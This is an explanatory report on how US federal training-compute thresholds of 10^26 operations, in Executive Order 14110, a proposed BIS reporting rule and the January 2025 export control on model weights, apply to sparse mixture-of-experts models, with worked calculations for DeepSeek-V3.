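# How US federal and state training-compute thresholds count sparse AI models

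## Why does a sparse model need fewer training operations than its size suggests?

A training-compute threshold is a legal test that classifies AI models by the amount of arithmetic used to train them. Since 2023, the US federal government, California and New York have each written rules that apply specifically to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on whole numbers or on floating-point numbers, which computers use to represent fractions. An operation on floating-point numbers is called a FLOP.

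The test's appeal is mostly practical. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study of the EU's 10^25-operation threshold for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out that models trained with more operations have tended to be more capable. A developer can also estimate the number of operations before training starts, and outsiders can check it. They call the link between operations and capability imperfect, since better methods keep reducing the number of operations needed to train a capable model.

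A large language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words, represented as numbers. The model calculates its predictions using parameters, which are adjustable values that start out random. During training, a computer runs passages through the model, compares each predicted token with the real one, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

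A dense model uses essentially all of its parameters to process every token, so a bigger model needs proportionally more arithmetic. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters or connections for each token. Describing its size therefore takes two figures, total parameters (all the values the model learned) and active parameters (those that process one token). Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, has 405 billion of both. DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active parameters.

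Developers can also make a model sparse at a fine-grained level by setting half the parameters in each small block to zero. But mixture-of-experts models are by far the most common sparse models, and their design is what makes the gap between size and training operations so wide.

### One token through a mixture-of-experts layer

DeepSeek-V3 is a good example because its technical report gives its dimensions (DeepSeek, 2024). The model has 61 layers, and a token enters each layer as a list of 7,168 numbers. The first stage of a layer, attention, mixes in information from earlier tokens. The second stage, a feed-forward network, processes each token separately. In all but the first three layers, DeepSeek split this second stage into 257 small networks, called experts. One expert runs for every token, and the model selects which of the other 256 also run for each token.

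A router chooses which of the 256 experts process each token. For each expert, it multiplies the token's numbers by a stored list of 7,168 values, adds the products and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. A small correction to each score then lowers the rank of overloaded experts and raises that of idle ones. The eight experts with the highest corrected scores process the token, along with the one that always runs. The layer weights the eight outputs by their original scores, adds them to the output of the expert that always runs, and passes the result to the next layer. The other 248 experts do no arithmetic for this token.

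The token used roughly 5% of the layer's parameters. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists 187 million parameters in attention, 1.8 million in the router and 11.3 billion in the 257 experts, or about 44 million per expert. The nine experts that ran have 396 million parameters. Adding attention and the router brings the total to about 585 million, out of 11.5 billion in the layer. Across all layers, plus the matrix that produces the final prediction, the token used just under 37 billion parameters.

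DeepSeek left the first three layers dense. Each has a single feed-forward network with 396,361,728 parameters, exactly as many as the nine experts that process a token in a later layer. Apart from the router's small share, a token therefore requires no more arithmetic in a layer with 257 experts than in a dense one.

Idle experts still take up memory. *DynaMoE* (2026), a paper on routers that vary the number of experts per token, treats total parameters as affecting storage but not the operations per token. An expert that is idle for one token is usually in use for another. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) shows that when a model handles many tokens at a time, the chips read nearly all the experts from memory on every pass, although each token uses only a few.

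### Six operations per parameter per token

The standard estimate of training arithmetic comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020). Nearly all the computation in a language model is multiplying lists of numbers by grids of parameters. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, so a grid of a million parameters needs about two million operations per token. This count covers the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction.

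Training also needs a backward pass, which traces the error back through the layers and costs about twice as much. The reason is that every grid has two jobs in it. The error has to travel on to the layer below, which takes a second multiplication the size of the first. The computer also has to work out how far to shift each parameter in the grid itself, which takes a third. *MoRE* (2026), a paper on cheaper routers, itemises the bill in this way, with two operations for each of the three multiplications. DeepSeek names the same three in its description of how it trained V3. Two plus four is six, which gives the rule:

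training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor depends on whether a multiplication and an addition performed together count as one operation or two. Chips often perform the pair as one fused step, which some developers report as a single operation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method page of a research group that tracks training compute, counts it as two, to match how manufacturers state chip speeds. Counting each fused step as one operation would halve every figure below.

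For a sparse model, the rule must count only the active parameters. An expert that does not run on a token produces no output for it, so no error flows back through that expert and the token does not contribute to updating its parameters. Training therefore skips all three multiplications for each of those parameters, and so all six operations.

Total parameters affect the operation count in one step, when the training software updates every parameter after each batch of tokens. DeepSeek-V3's batches held about 63 million tokens for most of the run, so the run had only about 240,000 updates in all. Even at 20 operations per parameter per update, the updates would take about 3×10^18 operations, around a millionth of the training total.

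The shortcut agrees closely with more careful counting. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) compared six times active parameters with a detailed formula for mixture-of-experts models. The ratio between the two stayed close to one at every level of sparsity, and the remaining gap shrank as the models grew. The formula in *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021) does not include the number of experts. Epoch AI and Erben and colleagues both use active parameters, and so does *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates training emissions and adds a correction for routing. This is an engineering convention, and a statute could define the count differently.

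### DeepSeek-V3, counted and checked

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the 37 billion active parameters gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3×10^24 operations. Applying the same rule to all 671 billion parameters gives 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 6.0×10^25 operations, which is 18 times as many.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the company, gives the training compute per token of four models for passages of 4,096 tokens. The table compares these figures with the rule's estimates, in billions of operations per token.

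| Model | Type | 6 × active parameters | 6 × total parameters | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | sparse | 126 | 1,416 | 155 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | sparse | 222 | 4,026 | 250 |
| Qwen 72B | dense | 432 | 432 | 394 |
| Llama 405B | dense | 2,430 | 2,430 | 2,448 |

The rule, applied to active parameters, is off by up to about a fifth in either direction. Using total parameters for the sparse models gives estimates that are too high by a factor of 9 for V2 and 16 for V3. At 250 billion operations per token, V3's full training run takes 3.7×10^24 operations, some 13% more than the active-parameter estimate. The per-token figures are DeepSeek's own, and the stated passage length suggests that the company calculated them from the model's design rather than measuring them on the chips.

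A cruder but more independent check uses the hardware's maximum speed. The initial training run took 2.664 million chip-hours. The speeds and utilisation rates that Zhao and colleagues report imply a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second for each chip in a 16-bit number format, and the 8-bit format that DeepSeek used for most of the work doubles that in theory. If every chip had run at that doubled peak throughout, the total would have been about 1.9×10^25 operations. The count based on total parameters is three times that, so the cluster could not have performed it.

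### What the rule leaves out

Attention accounts for most of the 13% gap. To compare a token with earlier tokens, attention multiplies numbers computed from the tokens by each other, not by parameters, so a rule based on parameters leaves out these operations. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) describes this omission as the rule's only non-negligible error.

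The number of operations DeepSeek-V3 uses to compare tokens can be estimated from two speeds that Zhao and colleagues report for the same run. Each token is compared only with earlier tokens, so half of the full grid of comparisons is unnecessary, and engineers disagree on whether to count it. The speeds work out to about 250 billion operations per token with half the grid counted and 280 billion with all of it, so half the grid accounts for about 30 billion. Subtracting that from 250 billion leaves 220 billion, almost exactly six times the 37 billion parameters the model uses for each token.

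Thirty billion operations would be under 1% of the parameter work in a dense model of V3's size. They are a larger share in V3 because splitting the feed-forward stage into experts removed most of the other arithmetic and left the attention arithmetic unchanged.

The number of operations attention needs per token also rises in proportion to the length of the passage, so the total for a passage rises with the square of its length. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on passages of about 4,000 tokens, then ran two short phases at 32,000 and 128,000. At the longest setting, attention would need nearly a trillion operations per token, more than four times as many as all the active parameters. Those two phases used under 1% of the tokens but over 4% of the chip-hours. For Llama 3.1 405B, which saw very long texts in about 5% of its training, Erben and colleagues calculate 3.8×10^25 operations with the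 simple rule and 4.06×10^25 with a detailed formula. They advise using the detailed formula if developers start to train mainly on passages above 100,000 tokens.

The router adds far fewer operations. *MoRE* counts 14 operations per router parameter because tokens must also be sent to the experts and back. For DeepSeek-V3, that comes to about 1.5 billion operations per token, or 0.6% of the published figure.

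Both parameter-based counts describe an ideal run in which the chips do each calculation once. A third method, the executed-operation count, includes all the arithmetic the chips performed in training, including repeated and wasted work. Developers often repeat work deliberately to save memory, discarding intermediate results and calculating them again during the backward pass. *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* assumes a complete second forward pass for this recalculation, which raises the count from six operations per active parameter to eight. DeepSeek recalculated only selected steps and describes the extra computation as minor.

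Executed operations can be counted from hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the hours they ran and the share of the peak they achieved, provided that share is based on a measure of what the chips did. Erben and colleagues prefer this method for regulation, partly because it does not require a developer to reveal the model's design. However, the share developers usually report, model FLOP utilisation, is calculated from the tokens processed and the operations the model should need to process them. It excludes repeated work, so using it gives a result close to the total calculated from active parameters.

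### When the choice of count decides coverage

DeepSeek-V3 stays under 10^26 on any of these methods, so for V3 the choice has no legal effect. It is easy to construct a model for which it does. Take one with 1 trillion total parameters, 50 billion of them active, and train it on 30 trillion tokens:

- The active-parameter count is 6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion = 9×10^24, less than a tenth of the threshold.
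- The total-parameter count is 6 × 1 trillion × 30 trillion = 1.8×10^26, nearly double the threshold.

A dense model of the same size, trained on the same text, would actually perform the 1.8×10^26 operations. The sparse model would perform far fewer, only 1.2×10^25 even with a complete second forward pass. Repeated or wasted work would have to multiply the operation count based on active parameters by eleven for the chips to execute 10^26 operations.

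The result is not specific to 30 trillion tokens. With these parameters, the operation count based on total parameters passes 10^26 at about 17 trillion tokens, and the count based on active parameters passes it at about 333 trillion. Between those two points, the model is over the threshold only if total parameters are used.

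## What did Executive Order 14110 and its proposed reporting rule count?

The 10^26 figure entered US policy through *Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required the Department of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful AI models. Its wording suggests that the threshold counted the arithmetic performed in training, so a sparse model's idle experts would have added almost nothing to the total. The order did not specify a counting method, and the rule Commerce later proposed specified only part of one.

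### The conditions in section 4.2(b)

Section 4.2(b) applied the reporting duties to "any model that was trained using a quantity of computing power greater than" a set number of "integer or floating-point operations". The number was 10^26 for most models and 10^23 for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA or protein sequences.

A separate condition covered computing clusters whose machines were in a single data centre, connected at over 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. Because this condition measured capacity, an owner would have had to report a large enough cluster even if it only ever trained sparse models using far fewer than 10^26 operations.

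All these numbers applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions. The order directed the Secretary to do so, and to update the conditions regularly, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce could therefore have changed the threshold, or written a counting rule for sparse models, without a new order from the president.

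A company developing a covered model, or showing an intent to develop one, had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from attack
- who owned and held the model's parameters, and how they were protected
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

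Cluster owners had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began collecting this information through a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024.

### Why idle experts add nothing

The condition depends on the computing power a model "was trained using", measured in operations. Idle experts perform no operations, so they add nothing to the count. The condition does not refer to the model's size.

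The order's threshold for models refers to the computing power used, while its condition for clusters refers to "theoretical maximum computing capacity". This difference makes it hard to defend a looser reading in which idle experts count as computing power because they occupy memory and so tie up chips.

The phrase is less clear about which method a developer should use. Read literally, "trained using" favours the executed-operation count, since chips use computing power on repeated calculations as well as new ones. But the order has no formula, no mention of hardware records and no instruction on repeated or wasted work. A neighbouring provision, about cloud companies whose foreign customers train large models, covers a model that "requires" more than 10^26 operations, which better fits an ideal run without repetition. The order does not explain the difference in wording. Idle experts add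 nothing to the count under either verb.

The duty to report plans also created a practical problem, because a company has no hardware records for a model it has not yet trained. It can only forecast the total compute from the model's design and the number of training tokens, which for a sparse model means starting from active parameters.

The order's definition of an operation is also ambiguous. It defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", and defines an integer operation similarly. In programming, an assignment stores a value under a name. The basic step of training multiplies two numbers, adds the product to a running sum and stores the result. That step could count as one, two or three operations, depending on how one reads the definition.

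The usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token counts two operations for each step. Counting one per step would give three per parameter per token, and counting three would give nine. DeepSeek-V3's total would be between 1.6×10^24 and 4.9×10^24 operations, far below the threshold in every case. But a model that used 7×10^25 operations on the usual count would cross the threshold, at 1.05×10^26, if each stored result also counted as an operation.

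### "At least tens of billions of parameters"

The order's reporting duties concerned "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as broadly trained, widely applicable models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition covered only a model that "contains at least tens of billions of parameters", but did not specify whether this meant total or active parameters.

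The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model refers to the parameters a model "contains", which suggests total parameters. A sparse model contains all its experts, whether or not a given token uses them, and the order defines a model weight as a numerical parameter "within an AI model". On this reading, a sparse model's total parameters help determine whether it is a dual-use foundation model, while the number of operations used to train it determines whether it crosses the compute threshold.

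The ambiguity hardly matters at 10^26 operations. A model with 20 billion active parameters would need about 833 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, some 56 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. Any sparse model that crossed the threshold with a realistic amount of text would have tens of billions of parameters, whether one counts active or total parameters.

At the lower threshold for biological models, it can matter whether the definition means total or active parameters. A sparse model with 50 billion total parameters and 5 billion active ones would pass 10^23 operations after about 3.3 trillion training tokens, counting active parameters. It would meet the definition's requirement of tens of billions of parameters only if the definition means total parameters.

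The order does not make clear whether that would have exempted the model. The interim condition covered "any model" above the compute threshold, which suggests that the threshold temporarily replaced the definition of a dual-use foundation model. But the reporting duties applied to companies developing potential dual-use foundation models, which suggests that a model had to meet both the definition and the threshold.

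### The proposed rule of September 2024

The Bureau published a proposed reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. US persons, including companies, would have had to notify the Bureau every quarter if they were carrying out a large training run or planned one within six months. The Bureau would then have sent them questions and given them 30 days to answer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule kept the order's main threshold of 10^26 operations but changed several of the conditions around it. The reporting requirement applied to "any AI model training run using more than" that number of operations. The rule defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". This covered both initial training on large amounts of data and later fine-tuning, for example with human feedback.

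| Point | Order's interim conditions | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| What crosses 10^26 | a model | a training run |
| Biological models | 10^23 operations | left to a separate survey |
| A multiplication and addition together | not specified | two operations |
| Location of a cluster's machines | one data centre | no condition |
| Cluster network speed | over 100 gigabits per second | over 300 gigabits per second |
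| Cluster peak speed | 10^20 operations per second | over 10^20, "without sparsity" |

The most useful change for counting was a note stating that one multiply-accumulate computation, D = A × B + C, "should be counted as two operations", consistent with industry conventions. Storing the result in D would not have counted as a third. The note would have settled whether assignments count as operations in the main arithmetic of training, and it supports the factor of six.

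The words "without sparsity" apply only to a cluster's peak speed, not to whether a model is sparse. Some AI chips can skip zeros when half the parameters in each small block are zero, and manufacturers advertise a doubled peak speed for such work. The Bureau's wording excluded that doubled figure. A cluster would need about 101,000 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the 16-bit speed estimated earlier for DeepSeek's hardware, to reach 10^20 operations per second. At the doubled speed, it would need about 51,000.

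The condition for training runs has no such qualifier and does not mention experts, active parameters or total parameters. Like the order, it depends on the number of operations a run uses. The rule also dropped the parameter test from the trigger, so "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations would have required a notification. However, the Bureau wrote in the introduction to the Federal Register notice that it intended the requirements for dual-use foundation models, and it kept the phrase about tens of billions of parameters in its definitions.

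### Comments on how to count

The Bureau asked for comments on the thresholds, and at least two trade associations raised the counting method. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, pointed out that computing use can be calculated in several ways and asked for a baseline of consistency. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, also asked for consistent guidance. It found the definition of training unclear and wanted the rule to list activities developers would not have to report. Neither association mentioned sparse models.

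Both pointed the Bureau to the *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include major AI developers. The brief's recommendations would have filled many of the gaps in the proposed rule, mostly in ways that lower the count.

The Forum advised leaving out recomputation, the repeated work that saves memory, because it does not make the resulting model more capable. This advice would have mattered most near the threshold. If a developer repeated the whole forward pass, the chips would perform eight operations per active parameter per token instead of six. A run in which they performed 1.2×10^26 operations would then count as 9×10^25, and the developer would not have to report it. This count is a sensible measure of capability, but it is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of a run "using" a number of operations.

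The Forum would also exclude versions of a model that the developer trains and then abandons. It accepts compute totals calculated either with a formula based on the model's design or by multiplying the chip-days used by the chips' peak speed. The second method can greatly overstate the total if the chips run well below their peak. For DeepSeek-V3, it gives up to 1.9×10^25 operations, about five times the total based on the company's own per-token figure. The Forum suggests this method mainly for initial assessments, where an overestimate can still show that a model is clearly below a threshold.

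The brief mentions sparse models once, in an example of an acceptable approximation. The Forum would accept approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, such as ignoring the routers (gating networks) of mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3's routers could be left out because they account for well under 1% of its operations. Multiplying active parameters by six gives an estimate about 11% below the company's published figure, which is outside the 5% limit, so the developer would have to add the arithmetic that attention uses to compare tokens.

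The Forum's approach has critics. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (February 2025) describes the Forum as representing industry interests. The paper's first principle is to count all the computing that a project expends, which would include abandoned versions. It describes the question of which activities to count as still unresolved.

Other commenters were more concerned with the threshold itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, expected that the Bureau might have to lower it. MIRI (2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model trained with 10^25 operations would match a 10^26 model trained a little over two years earlier. MIRI still considered training compute the best measure available.

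Mozilla (2024) asked for the threshold to be reviewed about every six months, partly so that an outdated threshold would not cover more and more developers. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), from the think tank ITIF, recommended thresholds based on performance instead of compute. That would have avoided the counting problem for sparse models, but the Bureau would have had to choose the performance tests.

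### Where 10^26 came from

Neither the order nor the proposed rule explains why the threshold was 10^26. The Bureau came closest in its analysis of the rule's effect on small businesses, where it cited a survey of large models by Epoch AI and wrote that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time. The analysis compares the threshold with the models in use in 2024 and does not show how the White House chose it a year earlier.

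Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2×10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The drafters may have been aiming at the next generation of models, but that is an inference from the numbers.

It is unclear whether the estimate assumed a sparse model. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or design at release, so there was no official figure for active parameters. An estimate based on chips and training time would not need one. An estimate based on parameters and tokens would have to assume how many parameters each token used, and it would be too high if it treated a sparse model as dense. The comparison is therefore a rough guide to scale and cannot show that the drafters had sparse models in mind.

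### Revocation

The Bureau does not appear to have made the rule final. The AI policy database AGORA still listed it as proposed in mid-November 2024, a month after comments closed, in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

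The revocation ended the order's reporting duties and its interim 10^26 condition. It did not in itself remove the Bureau's power to survey industry, which comes from the Defense Production Act and an earlier executive order, but it withdrew the instruction that the proposed rule was meant to carry out. The Bureau had not yet settled how to count a training run. Trump's own order of June 2026 instead selects models by testing their cyber capabilities.

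## How did the January 2025 export control on model weights count operations?

Five days before President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published another rule that used the 10^26 figure. It restricted exports of model weights, the learned parameters of an AI model, and explained how to count operations in far more detail than the order or the proposed reporting rule. Its method is best read as counting only a sparse model's active parameters, although its one worked example is a dense layer. BIS repealed the control in November 2026.

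### What the control covered

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, mainly limited exports of AI chips. It also added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, which names items that can need an export licence. The entry covered the parameters of any AI model "trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'".

Sending such weights abroad required a licence, whatever the destination. An exception covered recipients headquartered in the United States or 18 close partners, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, if they had certain security measures and were not located in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. For most other destinations, BIS would refuse a licence by default. The control also applied to weights trained abroad on advanced chips subject to US export rules.

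BIS defined parameters as "any value learned during training", so the entry covered all of a sparse model's experts, including those that most tokens never use. But whether the entry applied depended on the number of operations, not the number of parameters.

BIS chose operations as a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It reasoned that models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations were already stored around the world, so controlling them would achieve little, while the next generation would make dangerous activities much easier. It also cited a general consensus that more compute improves performance, "given a fixed model architecture". Replacing a dense feed-forward network with experts changes the architecture, so this consensus does not imply that sparse and dense models trained with equal compute will perform equally well. BIS still set one threshold for both, and wrote that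 it would consider better measures as they became available.

### The counting rule in Technical Note 2

Technical Note 2 to the entry defines operations as the mathematical operations used for pre-training (the long initial stage of training) and for any later training, such as fine-tuning. Operations used to collect and curate the training data do not count. If a developer used a separate model to filter poor-quality pages out of its data, this exclusion would probably cover that model's operations.

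The total should include the "operations required to perform all steps" of training. The note includes forward and backward passes "for all relevant layers" and applies "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations".

The note's only worked example is a model made of a single densely connected layer, in which every input connects to every output. With *I* inputs and *O* outputs, the layer has *N* = *I* × *O* parameters. BIS counts its training operations as follows:

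- The forward pass takes *N* multiply-accumulate steps, or 2*N* operations.
- The backward pass takes 2*N* multiply-accumulate steps, or 4*N* operations.
- Each piece of training data therefore takes 6*N* operations, and a data set of size *D* takes 6*ND*.

This is the standard rule of six operations per parameter per token. Like the proposed reporting rule, it counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations and does not count storing the result.

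The wording favours counting only the operations that the mathematics of training requires, rather than every operation the chips performed. Repeating part of the forward pass is not one of these, because it is done only to save memory on limited hardware. If the chips repeated the whole forward pass, they would perform eight operations per active parameter, but the count under the note would still be six.

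The note's opening sentence is in some tension with its later, more specific wording. The opening sentence refers to operations "used" for training, and a developer that lost a week of work in a crash and repeated it would have used more operations than the training required. The later wording suggests leaving the repeated week out, but the note does not directly address failed work.

### Applying the note to experts

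Neither the note nor the rest of the entry mentions sparse models. The best argument for counting only active parameters rests on the word "required". In each mixture-of-experts layer of DeepSeek-V3, only nine of the 257 experts process a given token, which takes about 2.4 billion operations during training. The other 248 require no arithmetic for that token, and counting them as well would bring the total to 68 billion operations per layer.

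The phrase "relevant layers" is weaker support for excluding idle experts. Every token passes through the mixture-of-experts layer, so the layer as a whole is relevant to every token. The phrase excludes idle experts only if each expert counts as having its own layers. That is a fair technical description, since an expert is a small stack of densely connected layers, but the note does not state this. The note also refers to "all relevant operations", which does not depend on how layers are divided.

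The note's formula also leads to the active-parameter count when applied to each expert separately. For each expert, *D* is the number of tokens that the expert processed. The router sent each of DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens to eight of 256 experts, so an average expert trained on about 463 billion. The remaining expert trained on all of them. For one layer, with about 44 million parameters per expert:

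- The 256 experts that the router chooses among took 6 × 44 million × 463 billion operations each on average, or about 3.1×10^22 together.
- The expert that always runs took 6 × 44 million × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.9×10^21.

The total is about 3.5×10^22 operations, the same as multiplying the nine active experts' combined 396 million parameters by six and by 14.8 trillion tokens. Using all 11.3 billion expert parameters instead gives about 1.0×10^24, some 29 times as many, which would be right only if every expert had trained on every token.

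### The case for counting total parameters

The opposite reading is that *N* always means total parameters. BIS wrote that the model in its example has "a total of" *N* learned parameters, and it defined parameters as any learned value. Under this reading, the formula for a sparse model is six times total parameters times tokens.

For the 1-trillion-parameter sparse model constructed earlier, the choice decides whether an export needs a licence, because only the total-parameter count passes 10^26.

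This reading fits poorly with the note, which expressly includes convolution and pooling, two operations the formula miscounts. Convolution, common in image models, applies the same small set of parameters at many positions in an image. A filter with nine parameters applied at 10,000 positions takes 90,000 multiply-accumulate steps in the forward pass, so using nine as *N* would understate the work by a factor of 10,000. Pooling combines neighbouring values and usually has no learned parameters, so the formula would count zero operations for it.

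BIS cannot have meant the formula, six times the number of learned parameters, to apply to every kind of model. It works for the example because a dense layer uses each parameter once per piece of data in the forward pass. A convolution uses its parameters more often, and a mixture-of-experts layer uses most of its parameters less often.

The "implementation" that the note disregards is better understood as how the software carries out the routing, although a supporter of the total-parameter count might argue that it includes the routing itself. Routing affects what the model computes. If every expert contributed to every token's result, it would be a different model with different outputs. By contrast, a developer could write inefficient software that runs all 257 experts and multiplies the unwanted outputs by zero. That software would train the same model, and the unnecessary arithmetic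 would not count under the note.

A better argument is based on the purpose of the control. If a sparse model outperforms a dense one trained with the same number of operations, a count based on active parameters understates the sparse model's capability relative to the dense model's. That could justify a lower threshold for sparse models, but not counting arithmetic that training never required.

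The active-parameter reading is therefore much stronger, but counting six operations per active parameter per token only approximates the total. The note requires counting "all steps", including the arithmetic that attention uses to compare tokens, which the formula leaves out. DeepSeek-V3's total under the note would therefore be close to the 3.7×10^24 operations implied by the company's per-token figure, rather than the formula's 3.3×10^24.

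Cloud companies also had to judge whether a model was covered, but with less information than its developer. BIS added a warning for companies that provide computing to train a covered model for a customer headquartered outside the United States and its 18 close partners. The provider should ask whether the customer intended to export the model. A provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but may not know how many parameters the model uses per token. It could use the chips' peak speed to calculate the maximum number of operations the training could have used. If that maximum was below 10^26, as it was for DeepSeek-V3, the provider could rule out coverage without knowing the model's design. A higher maximum would not show whether the model was covered.

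### When another model generated the training data

Developers often use knowledge distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's outputs to give it similar capabilities. New York's RAISE Act once had a separate test for distillation. Under Technical Note 3 to the export control, the larger model's operations could count towards the smaller model's total.

Under the note, if more than 10% of a model's training operations involve unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer must add the operations used to generate that data to the count. If the generating model's parameters are also unpublished, the developer must add all the operations used to train that model.

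A sparse model with 100 billion total parameters, 10 billion of them active, takes 6×10^23 operations to train on 10 trillion tokens. Suppose 2 trillion of those tokens were generated by a large unpublished model with 500 billion active parameters, which was trained on 40 trillion tokens. Training the large model took 1.2×10^26 operations. Generating the data took about 2×10^24, because producing a token requires only a forward pass, at two operations per active parameter.

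| Training data for the small model | Operations added | Small model's total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% from the large model, nothing published | 1.22×10^26 | 1.23×10^26 |
| 20%, but the large model's parameters are published | 2×10^24 | 2.6×10^24 |
| 20%, but the generated data are published | none | 6×10^23 |
| 8% from the large model, nothing published | none | 6×10^23 |

In the top row, the small model exceeds the threshold even though its own training is only about 0.5% of its total. Cutting the large model's share of the data from 20% to 8% reduces the small model's total by a factor of about 200. Counting the small model's total parameters instead of its active ones would add only 5.4×10^24 operations and would not change the outcome in any row.

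How the developer counts the larger model's training operations can affect whether the small model crosses the threshold. If the larger model were the 1-trillion-parameter sparse model described above, its training would add 9×10^24 operations to the small model's count using active parameters, or 1.8×10^26 using total parameters. The small model would cross the threshold only with the second figure.

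The note can also cover a model when neither the model nor its generator crosses the threshold alone. Suppose an unpublished generator took 8×10^25 operations to train, and the model trained on its output took another 2.5×10^25. The total is 1.05×10^26, which exceeds the threshold even before counting the operations used to generate the data. The newer model would be covered unless another exclusion applied, but the generator would not.

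If several unpublished models generated the data, the developer adds the training operations of only the model that took the most operations to train, and must not count any operation twice. The note is unclear about whether the 10% condition then applies to each model separately or to all of them together. The main condition refers to a single model, but the sentence about several models could refer to their combined share. For example, if three models each supplied the data for 6% of the training operations, no single model would exceed 10%, but together they would account for 18%.

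In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives scores and learns from the results, so an earlier version of the model generates its training data. BIS treats different versions of a model as a single data-generation model. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished attempts, Technical Note 3 would require the developer to add the operations that produced those attempts, unless the developer had already counted them under Technical Note 2 as a required step. The developer would not add the model's earlier training again, because the total already includes it.

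### Published models and a threshold that could rise

The entry did not cover parameters that their developer had published. It also excluded models derived from published ones, unless the additional training used more than 2.5×10^25 operations or 25% of the number defined in Note 2 to the entry, whichever was higher.

Note 2 (separate from Technical Note 2) could also exclude unpublished models from the control. It excluded those trained with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to match the most capable published model, as judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. The exclusion mattered only if that number was above 10^26, because the entry did not cover models below 10^26.

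If matching the best published model with published methods required at least 3×10^26 operations, an unpublished model trained with 2×10^26 operations would not be controlled. In January 2025, this exclusion probably exempted no models, because BIS knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The result is different if the best published model is the 1-trillion-parameter sparse model and its developer has also published the training method. Matching it would then take at most 9×10^24 operations, so Note 2 would exempt no additional models. An unpublished dense model trained with 2×10^26 operations would still need an export licence, even if it were less capable than the sparse model, which anyone could download.

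That outcome conflicts with BIS's explanation. BIS wrote that it would not require a licence for unpublished models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", since nobody would have a reason to steal them. But Note 2 compares models by operations, not capability, and a much more efficient model can be more capable than one trained with more operations.

The mismatch could also exempt models that BIS wanted to control. Suppose the number under Note 2 were 3×10^26, and a company used secret methods to train a sparse model with 2×10^26 operations that outperformed every published model. Note 2 would exclude it from the control. This was a realistic possibility, because BIS wrote that secret improvements were helping developers of unpublished models get more capability from the same compute.

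Using total parameters would loosen the control in some cases. It would raise the published sparse model's figure from 9×10^24 to 1.8×10^26 operations. An unpublished dense model trained with 1.5×10^26 operations would then fall below the Note 2 number and would not be controlled.

If the developer of the published sparse model released its parameters but kept the training method secret, matching it with the best published methods might take more than 9×10^24 operations. If the model learned from a large unpublished model's output, the operations used to train that unpublished model might also count under Technical Note 3.

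BIS added that the number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", to give exporters certainty. For example, once the number had reached 3×10^26, it would not fall even if someone later published a sparse design that achieved the same capability with 5×10^25. A company whose model had been free of the control would therefore not need a licence because of another developer's progress.

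The rule against decreases helps only if the less efficient model comes first. If the efficient sparse model reaches that level of capability first, the threshold starts at 5×10^25 and never rises to 3×10^26. Two periods with equally capable published models could therefore have different thresholds, depending on the order in which developers published their methods.

To determine the number of operations, companies could rely on BIS guidance or on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. If neither existed, they had to ask BIS for a classification instead of using their own estimate.

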